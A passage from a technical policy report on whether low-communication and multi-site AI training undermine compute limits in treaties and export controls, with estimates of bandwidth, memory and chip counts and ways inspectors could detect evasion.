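Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 with slightly less computation. Consilience, a model from Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU, but that score comes from an early stage of an ongoing project. Consilience also used a different method, which compresses the exchange at every step instead of making exchanges less frequent.

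These comparisons can't reveal a penalty of 1.5-fold or less, because the models also differ in their training data. The Covenant model scored 61.1% on MMLU after about a trillion tokens, according to an interim evaluation in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), the paper that introduced SparseLoCo. The finished model scored six points higher after a last phase of training on better data, so much of its lead over Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, probably came from the choice of data. After further training as a chatbot, it beat K2's chatbot on a set of hard mathematics problems, 26.3% to 19.1%, but trailed on grade-school arithmetic, 63.9% to 79.0%. The results do show that infrequent, compressed exchanges don't ruin a model of this size.

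### The gap to the frontier

Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, they now use more than 6,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that training over the internet was catching up with frontier training. The compute used in the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If internet and frontier training both kept growing at their current rates, internet training would reach the frontier in about five and a half years. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it did not clearly continue the trend.

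Covenant's network may be further behind frontier data centers in computing power than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI put the network at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about one three-hundredth of what a frontier data center could devote to training. But 20 machines working at the pace Lidin and colleagues report would perform only about 8 × 10^16, and would take about 200 years to repeat Grok 4's training run.

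Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle. Its estimate starts from INTELLECT-1, which reduced traffic only by using eight-bit numbers and exchanging updates rarely. Four-bit numbers and sparsification would allow a model eight times larger over the same links, and hence 64 times as much computation. Streaming could then double the model's size, for another factor of four. Multiplying INTELLECT-1's training computation by both factors gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's. Nobody has tested the full combination, and each method could degrade the model somewhat.

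Gathering enough accelerators looks harder. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak, enough for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Financial rewards have attracted about $30 billion of equipment to the Bitcoin network, a sum that would buy enough AI computing power for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From this, Epoch AI concludes that networks for training over the internet could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold in the coming years but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

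That forecast depends on how many accelerators small companies and volunteers can pool. It is weak evidence about a government or large company that already owns hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The main constraints for such an owner would be bandwidth and lost efficiency.

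## How far do low-communication methods weaken the bound?

Links of 10 gigabits per second per island made the job about 200 times slower when the example site's 16 islands exchanged gradients at every step. One island working alone would have finished sooner, so a verifier could have treated the islands as separate. Low-communication training removes nearly all of that slowdown. If each island takes 100 local steps between exchanges and sends eight bits per number, it computes for about 590 seconds per round and needs about 600 seconds to exchange its update. If it computes and exchanges at the same time, all 16 islands train together at almost full speed.

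### The example site again

The model still has 400 billion parameters, and the islands still share batches of 16 million tokens. At eight bits per number, an update is 0.4 terabytes, and each of the 16 islands sends and receives 0.75 terabytes per exchange. Four-bit updates halve both figures. The table shows how much all 16 islands could compute in 90 days. Adding islands sometimes slows a job down, so the last column gives the total for the best choice of islands.

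| Bandwidth per island | Local steps | Bits per number | Slowdown with all 16 | FLOP with all 16 | FLOP with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 1 | 16 | 200-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 (one island) |
| 10 gigabits per second | 100 | 8 | Almost none | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 (all 16) |
| 100 megabits per second | 500 | 4 | 10-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 (three islands) |
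| 1 megabyte per second | 500 | 4 | 130-fold | 4.0 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 (one island) |

With 500 local steps and four-bit updates, links between islands become useful above about 34 megabits per second per island. With a complete model in every island and a 16-bit exchange at every step, the threshold would be about 68 gigabits per second, 2,000 times higher. A 10-gigabit link is therefore no longer evidence that two islands are separate. Even at 100 megabits per second, joining islands roughly doubles what one island could do alone. At 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second, joining them gains nothing, so a link that slow is still evidence that they are separate.

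In a published simulation of Llama 3.1 405B with 100 local steps, Charles and colleagues found that a 2-gigabit link would keep the accelerators computing half the time. Their steps took 26 seconds. Adjusting for the example's 5.9-second steps and smaller updates gives about 4.4 gigabits per second, within a factor of three of the example's 10. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a real test on a much smaller model, with 12 billion parameters. The model trained about as fast on accelerators at separate sites as on accelerators at one site, while ordinary data-parallel training across the separate sites was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

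Training across islands improves the model less per operation. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted implies that 16 replicas need about 1.9 times as much computation as one to reach the same quality, though they tested at most eight. On that estimate, 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP across the 16 islands would produce a model as good as an ordinary run of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still eight times what one island could do. If an agreement sets its limit in FLOP, the verifier shouldn't subtract this loss, because the wasted operations also count toward the limit.

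The 130-fold slowdown at 1 megabyte per second assumes four-bit updates, and stronger compression could reduce it. The compression that worked for Covenant-72B would shrink an update by a further factor of 18, to about 11 gigabytes for the example model. Nobody has reported combining it with 500 local steps at this scale. If the combination worked, two islands could train together at full speed over links of 1 megabyte per second. If a central machine could also compress the combined update as strongly as the individual ones, all 16 islands could compute about as much as four islands at full speed. Bigger batches would also help the cheat by making exchanges less frequent. Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size grows with roughly the cube root of the number of replicas, so low-communication training tolerates bigger batches than ordinary training.

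Smaller islands make the limit more robust. Suppose the site consisted of 128 pods of 128 accelerators, with the same bandwidth per accelerator. Under the same generous assumptions, and with batches of 16 million tokens, all the pods together could compute about as much as four of them at full speed, or about a thirtieth of what the undivided site could do.

### Rahman's simulator

A cheat might also avoid large sites by training across many small ones over ordinary internet connections. Rahman (2026) estimates how far someone could get this way in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The paper is one of six that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists for Rahman and Scher's team at a July workshop on AI governance research.

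In the main scenario, each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, above which MIRI's proposed treaty would require registration. Its connection carries 100 megabits per second, and training can last about two years. The tenth-of-a-second delay between sites hardly matters, because sending an update takes thousands of times longer.

The simulator multiplies the operations that the sites perform by an efficiency, which is the product of up to four factors:

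- **Local steps.** The factor is 1 − α × log10(H), where α shrinks as models grow. For a 250-billion-parameter model α is about 0.05, so 50 local steps give a factor of about 0.91.
- **Compression.** Rahman assumes 150-fold compression and, relying on Covenant-72B, a factor of 0.99.
- **Replicas.** Copies that train on different text drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of what each learned. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is the largest source of loss in most of the runs.
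- **Activations.** This factor applies only when several sites share one copy of the model and compress the activations they send one another.

A further adjustment lowers the value of runs that train a small model on far more text than is efficient.

Rahman concludes that someone evading the rules could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold without owning any site large enough to need registration. Distributed runs equivalent to single-site runs of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would need hardware costing about $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion, respectively. The 10^25 run would cost about three times as much as it would at a single site. Rahman says that runs limited to six months would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins.

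The cost depends heavily on bandwidth once the links become very slow. These are Rahman's figures for the 10^25 run:

| Bandwidth per site | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | $13 million |
| 300 megabits per second | $19 million |
| 100 megabits per second | $31 million |
| 30 megabits per second | $119 million |
| 10 megabits per second | $2.8 billion |

Cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second raises the cost less than threefold, but cutting it to 10 megabits per second raises the cost a further 90-fold. The 10-megabit run needs about 90 times as many sites as the 100-megabit run but performs about the same number of operations, so its accelerators must be idle nearly all the time. In the worked example too, very slow links still restrict training, but moderately slow ones barely do.

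### How much weight the simulation can bear

Rahman warns that the results rely on large extrapolations. The main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, while the simulated runs use models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. Covenant-72B, the largest real run of this kind, used about a hundredth of the computation that Rahman expects to be feasible. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

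The replica factor is the weakest part, because it causes the most loss and the evidence for it covers such a limited range. The simulator gives an overall efficiency of 0.60 for seven sites and 0.37 for 34. The formula from Charles and colleagues implies similar replica losses, but it isn't an independent check, because Rahman used their experiments to set the factor. The compression setting may also overstate the saving for very large networks. It comes from a run with about 20 machines, and the saving would disappear with about 300 replicas if each one had to download every other replica's update.

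Other assumptions underestimate what a cheater could achieve. Rahman says the extrapolations are typically pessimistic and points out that Covenant-72B did better than was possible in the simulator's first version, which assumed only 16-fold compression.

Rahman also claims that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models", but the paper's own figures don't support this. In the largest simulated run, the sites perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. After applying all the penalties, Rahman estimates that this is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of efficient training at a single site. That is about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and less than a twentieth of its estimate for Grok 4. The run would far exceed a limit set in FLOP, yet its model would probably be well behind the frontier. Rahman says the penalty for small models is too harsh when they train on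 only modestly more text than is efficient, because developers often choose a smaller model that is cheaper to serve, but the model in this run trains on 51 times the efficient amount.

### Capped sites and dispersed sites

Rahman advises against bandwidth caps, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin call them a promising approach. Sarbakysh and Moskvin explain that Rahman asks whether chips with ordinary internet connections are safe to leave unmonitored. They study what happens when a verifier restricts links to far below their normal speed.

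The first difference is who controls the links. Inspectors can examine every cable that leaves a pod at a declared site and install a limiter on it, but at an undeclared site the cheater chooses the connection. A fast one costs little compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars of accelerators. Rahman objects that governments can't audit every broadband customer, and that slowing everyone's connection would be politically unacceptable. This is a good argument against capping the public internet, but it doesn't apply to a pod behind a verifier's limiter.

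The units also differ in size and in how much data they may send. The table's last column divides each unit's bandwidth by its computing power, measured in H100s. If every unit processes the same amount of text per step, this ratio gives a rough idea of how long a unit's accelerators will wait.

| Case | Who controls the link | Computing power, in H100s | Bandwidth per unit | Bandwidth per H100 |
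|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed site | The cheat | Up to 16 | 12.5 megabytes per second | 780 kilobytes per second |
| Scher and Thiergart's pod | The verifier | 128 | 125 kilobytes per second | 1 kilobyte per second |
| Node in the 2026 prototype | The verifier | 0.6 | 1 megabyte per second | 1,600 kilobytes per second |
| Lucid Computing's rack | The verifier | About 160 | 125 megabytes per second | 760 kilobytes per second |

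Of the three caps, only the one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is much stricter than an ordinary internet connection. It allows about 1/800 as much data per H100 as Rahman's main scenario. Even Rahman's 10-megabit case, which costs billions of dollars, allows nearly 80 times as much as the cap. Rahman's results are therefore no reason to think the cap would fail at an inspected site.

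Low-communication methods cast doubt on the looser caps. Lucid Computing's rack has almost the same bandwidth per unit of computing power as a dispersed site with a 100-megabit connection, and Rahman finds that such sites can train together at moderate cost. The random router would hardly hinder such training. The prototype's limit looks even looser, but its nodes are too small to hold a large model. To judge a cap, an inspector therefore needs to know the computing power and memory of the hardware it limits, as well as the bandwidth it allows.

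Rahman's results also give a reason not to exempt a site because its connection is slow. A site with 16 H100s and a home internet connection can't train a frontier model by itself, but it can be one of thousands of replicas. Network evidence about such a site therefore bounds only what it could do alone.

### Memory as the fallback limit

Low-communication methods can cut traffic more than a thousandfold, but every island still has to hold the complete model and its training state. Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter for the parameters and Adam's optimizer state alone, if each number takes four bytes. The largest model that a group of islands can train is therefore the largest that fits in one of them.

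Inspectors can check this limit more easily than the traffic. They can look up an accelerator's memory by its model number, and no training method yet avoids storing a large model's training state somewhere. They would also have to count the servers' ordinary memory and drives, because an operator can move part of the training state there. Lucid Computing therefore recommends that operators declare each pod's storage and accept a cap on it.

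Memory limits model size only in small islands. The example's islands of 1,024 H100s have far more memory than they need, and even a pod of 128 could hold a model with 640 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters. A site with 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Rahman calculates that it could train a model with only about 91 billion parameters.

A cheat with small islands can still keep training a small model for as long as it likes, so memory doesn't limit the number of operations. It limits what those operations achieve. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 120N² operations. A run of C operations therefore uses

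C / (120N²)

times as much text as is efficient. For 10^26 FLOP, that is about five times for a 400-billion-parameter model and 100 times for one with 91 billion. The smaller model would need about 180 trillion tokens. Rahman admits to assuming that the cheat has enough good text, even though the largest runs would need more than anyone has so far gathered from the open web. A cheat who reused the same text would learn less from each pass.

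In Rahman's simulator, training on seven times the efficient amount of text wastes about three eighths of the effective computation, and training on 51 times that amount wastes about four fifths. A moderate excess is much less of a problem. Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, with up to four replicas, on 4 and 16 times the usual amount of text. The gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training stayed about the same.

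After this analysis, MIRI added memory to the definition of a cluster in its proposed treaty. Rahman estimates that the change reduces the largest model an unregistered site can train from 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A violator would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's earlier summary, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), said the cost would nearly double. By either estimate, the memory limit makes cheating more expensive and harder to conceal, but a rich violator could still afford it.

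### Splitting the model brings the traffic back

Spreading one copy of the model over several islands can get around a memory limit, but activations then have to cross the links between islands for every token, no matter how many local steps the replicas take.

For example, the 400-billion-parameter model would fit on four sites of 16 H100s each if its training state took no more than about 12 bytes per parameter. At 40% utilization, they would process about 10,600 tokens per second in total. Each token has 16,384 activations of two bytes each, so every boundary between sites would carry 2.8 gigabits per second in each direction. A site in the middle has two boundaries, so it would need about 5.5 gigabits per second each way, 55 times what a 100-megabit connection can carry.

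Compressing the activations 100-fold would make the traffic fit, but Pluralis Research's results at that level are weak evidence about a model 50 times larger than theirs. Rahman's largest runs depend on this kind of splitting and compression. On cautious values, passing compressed activations through eight stages leaves 56% of the useful computation. For a network of 2,000 sites, the quality-adjusted total is 49% lower on the cautious values than on Rahman's best guess.

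Lucid Computing's estimate of a 350-fold slowdown relies on the same effect, because it is for a model far too big for one pod. The company says the routing penalty would shrink roughly in proportion for a model only twice the size of today's. A memory limit works best against a cheat who wants a much larger model than anyone serves, because pods that serve today's models need enough memory to hold them.

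### What counting accelerators still bounds

No communication method lets an accelerator perform more operations. The example site's 16,384 H100s can still perform about 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or 5.1 × 10^26 in a year on the safest assumptions. Low-communication training affects whether all of those operations can go into one model. If the links between islands run at 10 gigabits per second or more, the verifier should assume that the whole site can train one model, and use the ceiling for the whole site. The lower ceiling for one island is safe only if the links carry no more than about a megabyte per second and the islands are small.

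Distributed training also increases the number of accelerators a cheat needs, which makes accurate chip counts more valuable. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s in one place. Matching Grok 4's quality with 10,000 replicas would take nearly a million, given the sixfold penalty that Epoch AI extrapolates for that many. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI accelerators at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in December 2025, so the cheat would have to hide about 6% of the world's stock.

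More time makes this much easier. Over Rahman's two years, the same run would take about 20,000 H100s at one site, or 120,000 with the sixfold penalty. Even the larger number is less than 1% of the December 2025 stock, so a verifier relying on chip counts alone would have to account for more than 99% of the world's accelerators.

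## What if the training job spans several sites?

A ceiling calculated for one building applies only if the training job stays inside it. The largest developers already train across several data centers. They run optical fiber between campuses (groups of data center buildings on one property) and exchange gradients over it at every step, so they don't need low-communication methods.

A training job that spans several sites needs little fiber between them. Suppose the example site of 16,384 H100s is linked to an identical site in another city. By the formula for islands, the two sites need about 2.2 terabits per second in each direction to train a dense model together at full speed, with batches of 16 million tokens. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, describe common equipment that sends up to 64 signals down one pair of glass fibers. Each signal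 has its own wavelength of light and carries 400 gigabits per second, for a total of about 25 terabits per second. One pair could therefore link the two sites using less than a tenth of its capacity, which would double the 90-day ceiling to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

### What operators have said

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, at multiple sites. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, confirmed this to the trade publication DCD but would not say how many sites were used. According to Google's technical report, the developers split the model across the TPUs within each pod and used data parallelism between pods. The report says the network's latency and bandwidth were sufficient for synchronous training, in which all replicas exchange gradients before any starts the next step.

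Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes using the same method to train a later family of models on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, in multiple data centers. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, though that figure may count short waits for the network as computing. Google attributes the rest of the time to recovering from faults.

Google doesn't give the distances. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, Epoch AI guesses that the Gemini 2.5 pods stood in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps on one campus. It also mentions a test in which NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Google's 2026 account of multi-site training over its front-end network gives no distances either.

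Microsoft has been the most open about its plans. Its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. A dedicated fiber network, the AI WAN (wide area network), connects them to each other and to older supercomputers. Microsoft says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single site. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job."

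Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained this way. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet," which suggests that Microsoft is building for future models. The evidence about OpenAI is secondhand. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites OpenAI for the claim that it trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers, at unknown distances from one another.

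Microsoft has not published the bandwidth between its sites. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, the industry analysts Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) estimate that the planned network will carry over 300 terabits per second and can be expanded to more than 10,000. They also estimate that each Fairwater accelerator building holds over 150,000 GB200s. If each had an 800-gigabit connection, the bandwidth inside one building would total about 120,000 terabits per second, 400 times the planned bandwidth between sites.

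That ratio does not prove that the sites operate separately. If two such buildings trained a dense model in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization, with DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens, they would need about 19 terabits per second between them. A mixture-of-experts model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions would need about 340 terabits per second, slightly more than the analysts' starting figure, though larger batches would reduce this requirement.

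### Why distance matters so little

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a message from Wisconsin to Atlanta takes at least 6 milliseconds. A training step takes seconds, and in data parallelism between two sites the gradients cross only once per step, so the delay hardly matters.

Other ways of dividing the work are much more sensitive to delay. If the sites used tensor parallelism on a model with 61 layers and four all-reduces per layer, each microbatch would be delayed 244 times. At 6 milliseconds per delay, that adds about 1.5 seconds per microbatch, and a training step may contain dozens of microbatches. Operators therefore keep tensor-parallel traffic inside a site.

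Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2024. They put the round-trip delay between the American coasts at 43.2 milliseconds and thought it would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. They also worried about stragglers, since a chip that runs 10% slow delays all the others in a synchronous run. They expected developers to synchronize often within a campus, less often within a region and least often across a continent. Synchronizing less often between distant sites would make training more efficient, but the Gemini runs suggest that developers can do without it, at least over short distances.

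### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI analyzed a much harder case, with hypothetical data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber ring would connect the sites. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million accelerators, enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is 100 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

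The imagined model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion process each token. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, so each step takes about 5 seconds. The study then works out how long an exchange of gradients takes:

1. At two bytes per number, the gradient is 144 terabytes.
2. The sites pass pieces of it around the ring in both directions, so each link carries about one gradient's worth of data each way.
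3. Each link between neighbors runs at 6,000 terabits per second in each direction, which takes 190 milliseconds.
4. The trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of a step. Even if the accelerators sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

The batch size is the least certain assumption, because Epoch AI extrapolates it from much smaller runs. The fitted rule that gives 35 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3 gives only about 360 million here. Each step would then take 1.6 seconds, and the same exchange would lengthen training by as much as 14%, which an operator could accept.

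The cost estimate also seems too low. Epoch AI puts the network at $410 million, under 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers. Its itemized costs cover the trenches, fiber and switches but apparently not the transceivers. The ring would need 345,000 transceivers running at 800 gigabits per second each. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, chosen only for illustration, they would add $1.7 billion. The network would still cost only about 2% as much as the data centers.

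A developer could split a training job across several sites, but Epoch AI expects most to prefer one large campus if they can get enough power there, because several sites mean more permits, more engineering and more links that can fail. It thinks companies will link sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts. Power shortages give honest operators a good reason to build the same links that would worry a verifier.

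### What pooling changes

If data centers across Europe can train a model together, a verifier has to count their combined compute. In the RAND report *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimate that Europe had the equivalent of 123,000 H100s in operation at the start of 2026, compared with about 1.4 million in the United States. Counting confirmed and likely projects, they expect 3.2 million in Europe by 2030 and at least 19.4 million in the United States.

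Training across sites lets Europe use its existing chips for a single job instead of leaving them in clusters too small for frontier work. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele also expect it to let more countries share the benefits of hosting data centers and to make power easier to secure, because power companies are more willing to supply several modest sites than one enormous one.

At 40% utilization, 123,000 H100s could perform 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about three quarters of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Suppose an agreement limited training runs to 10^26 FLOP. A site with 30,000 H100s would stay just under that limit in 90 days. Four such sites could each pass inspection and together train a model using nearly four times the limit.

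### One owner or many volunteers

Kryś and colleagues say that policy debates confuse distributed training with decentralized training. They define distributed training as one organization coordinating large pools of chips in different places, and decentralized training as a community contributing chips with no central body in charge. They give GPT-4.5 as an example of distributed training and INTELLECT-1 as an example of decentralized training, but note that no project has yet completely eliminated central control. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both, so readers have to check which kind a forecast is about.

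Training across a few large campuses requires dedicated fiber, which Epoch AI considers easy to track. Training across volunteers' computers requires only ordinary internet connections, so inspecting any one participant's network reveals almost nothing. But a project that recruits strangers has to advertise, distribute software and often pay people, which leaves other evidence.

If a cheat uses many small hidden sites, the case Rahman simulated, the sites have one owner, like a company's campuses, but their connections resemble those of volunteers. Unlike a volunteer project, the cheat doesn't need to recruit in public.

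| Arrangement | Links between sites | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One company with a few large campuses | Dedicated fiber | Equipment at each site, fiber routes, contracts, power supply |
| Many volunteers | Ordinary internet | Public recruitment, software, payments |
| One cheat with many small sites | Ordinary internet | Chip purchases, perhaps traffic records |

The last row is the hardest for a verifier. Network inspections are most useful for the first.

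### What an inspector at one site can record

Inspectors would start where fiber enters the building and count the strands, which set a high long-term limit on capacity. Patel and colleagues describe a system with 152 wavelengths on one pair, which at 800 gigabits each could carry 121.6 terabits per second. Operators often begin with a few wavelengths and add more later, so inspectors should treat an unused strand like an empty switch port and record what it could carry with new equipment at both ends. Even a small bundle can carry a lot of traffic, since all of the roughly 120 fiber pairs of one link in the 10-gigawatt study would fit in a single standard cable of 288 strands.

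Inspectors can tell from the equipment at the end of the fiber how much data it can carry now, and roughly how far. For distances up to about 50 kilometers, operators can use ZR transceivers, long-range modules that plug straight into an ordinary switch. These have the same casings as many short-range modules, so inspectors have to read the model numbers to tell them apart. Links over hundreds of kilometers usually need racks of telecom equipment, including transponders (similar to transceivers but more powerful), multiplexers that combine wavelengths, and routers. An inspector who finds such racks should ask where the other end of the link is.

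Some of the evidence lies outside the data centers. Long fiber routes need an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometers, so a cable from Wisconsin to Atlanta would pass through at least 11 amplifier stations. New trenches require permits, and leases and construction contracts can reveal a route's endpoints and capacity. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Transformer that Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fiber companies to connect its data centers (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*).

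Public totals of fiber mileage are less useful. Microsoft reports 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for its AI network, but if it counts each strand separately, as network companies often do, a single 288-strand cable about 420 miles long would account for all of it. A lack of construction doesn't show that sites are unconnected, because Patel and colleagues say most American cities have plenty of unused fiber that an operator could put into service.

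All of this is evidence of capacity. A cloud company also needs outgoing fiber for customers, backups and copying data between regions, and a wide link built for those purposes could later carry gradients. Low-communication training weakens the inference further, because with 100 local steps and 8-bit updates, the twin sites would need only 11 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business connection can provide.

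### Putting the sites together

An inspector at one end of a fiber can't tell from the strand alone where it leads. A second team at the declared far end can confirm the destination by checking that light sent from one site arrives at the other. The verifier can then compare declarations from all the sites, as it would compare the port lists of two switches. A link that appears in only one site's declaration may lead to an undeclared data center.

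Next the verifier would repeat the ceiling calculation for the whole group of sites, treating each site as an island and using the measured bandwidth between them. Sites A and C belong to the same group if both connect to B, even if they have no direct link. The inspections should take place at about the same time, or under seals. Otherwise an operator could disconnect a link before one visit and reconnect it before the next.

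Combining the findings also takes cooperation between organizations. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that QTS built the Atlanta site for Microsoft, which had it built for OpenAI's use, and that OpenAI also rents computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave and others. No single landlord or cloud provider would therefore see all the computing power one developer can use.

### Splitting a job between cloud providers

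A developer could exploit that gap by dividing a run into pieces, each below a reporting threshold, and renting chips for each piece from a different provider. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way to detect it using records that cloud providers mostly keep already.

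Their method first flags any job that exceeds a threshold for total operations, operations per second or bandwidth between nodes. For each customer, it then adds up flagged jobs that ran one after another, since the customer could have passed a partly trained model from one to the next. It also adds up flagged jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total is too large or the pace too fast, there is an inspection.

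The method assumes that fewer than about ten providers can host frontier training, and that they record the relevant measurements, identify their customers and share reports with one another or a regulator. Seferis and Fist consider sharing reports mainly a political problem. They argue for the method by reasoning through possible evasions and have not tested it on real workloads.

They argue convincingly that a cheat can add fake traffic or useless calculations to disguise a job, but can't remove the operations that training requires. To catch everything, they suggest flagging jobs of 10^24 operations or more if the legal limit is 10^26. A customer with 1,000 H100s reaches 10^24 in 12 days at the chips' peak rate, so the method would also flag a lot of ordinary business.

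It also works one customer at a time. If a cheat rents through several seemingly unrelated companies, the provider has to find their common owner through identity checks before anyone can add up the jobs. Developers that own their data centers are not cloud customers, so a verifier would need inspections for them.

Detecting simultaneous jobs depends on the data they exchange. In a run as big as Meta's, ordinary training of the 400-billion-parameter example model takes about a million steps and so exchanges roughly 800,000 terabytes of gradients. Seferis and Fist would set the detection threshold a few orders of magnitude below the normal volume, and note that even a 1,000-fold reduction leaves a lot of traffic. They admit that the method fails if the jobs exchange almost nothing.

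That failure seems likely to come sooner than they suggest. They rely on experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, but Covenant-72B has since shown that much larger models can tolerate heavy compression. If a cheat could combine that compression with 500 local steps, which nobody has tested at this scale, each half of the run would send only about 22 terabytes in total. An honest customer could send more by copying the model's full training state between providers four times. Kryś and colleagues add that a cheat could vary the time between exchanges to hide the regular pattern that Seferis and Fist hope to detect. They also warn that the method requires identifying customers and monitoring workloads, and that work on both is progressing too slowly.

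Seferis and Fist count the method as a success if it makes a forbidden training run take three years or more, because the frontier will have advanced by then. That is reasonable while other developers keep training bigger models. But if an agreement stops them, a developer who cheats could take three years and still finish ahead of everyone else.

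## What network thresholds have laws and treaty proposals used?

Most AI laws that set a threshold base it only on the number of operations used to train a model. According to Rahman, the EU's AI Act places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 does so above 10^26. Thresholds based on link speed are much rarer. The main examples are in American export controls, a presidential order that lasted less than 15 months, and MIRI's proposed treaty.

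### The export limit of 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a license to sell the most capable AI chips to China, and planned to refuse most applications. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came from the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It covered a chip only if the chip met two conditions:

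- Its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.
- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, apart from ordinary working memory, adding up all its connections in both directions.

NVIDIA's A100 was just over the first threshold. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 times 16 is 4,992. Its NVLink connections carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

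The second condition applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" that speed, so a manufacturer could not comply by shipping a fast chip with a slow setting. The rule used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so officials did not have to measure it.

NVIDIA responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. Zhao and colleagues give the H800's NVLink speed as 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. The connection to the rest of the server adds about 128, for a total of 528. The H800 was as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic used for AI, more than three times the first threshold, but its slower links put it outside the rule.

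The limit also did not restrict the back-end fabric. A 400-gigabit network card carries 100 gigabytes per second counting both directions, a sixth of what the rule allowed each chip. In the worked example of 16 islands, an island of 1,024 H100s needed about 2 terabits per second each way to train at full speed with the others, less than the 2.4 terabits per second that a single chip just under the export limit could send.

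### What DeepSeek did with the slower chips

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, and the chips' slower links affected how it arranged the work. Zhao and colleagues say it avoided tensor parallelism because of the reduced speed. According to the model's technical report, DeepSeek also limited communication by sending each token to experts in at most four nodes, and it used 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication instead of arithmetic.

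Even so, the chips were about as productive as Meta's. The technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, or 54 days on the whole cluster. The run took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, so each H800 performed 3.9 × 10^14 per second, compared with 4 × 10^14 for each H100 in Meta's Llama 3 run. The comparison somewhat favors the H800, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak rate is twice as high. Nobody appears to have published the same run on H100s, so it isn't clear how much the slower links slowed DeepSeek's training.

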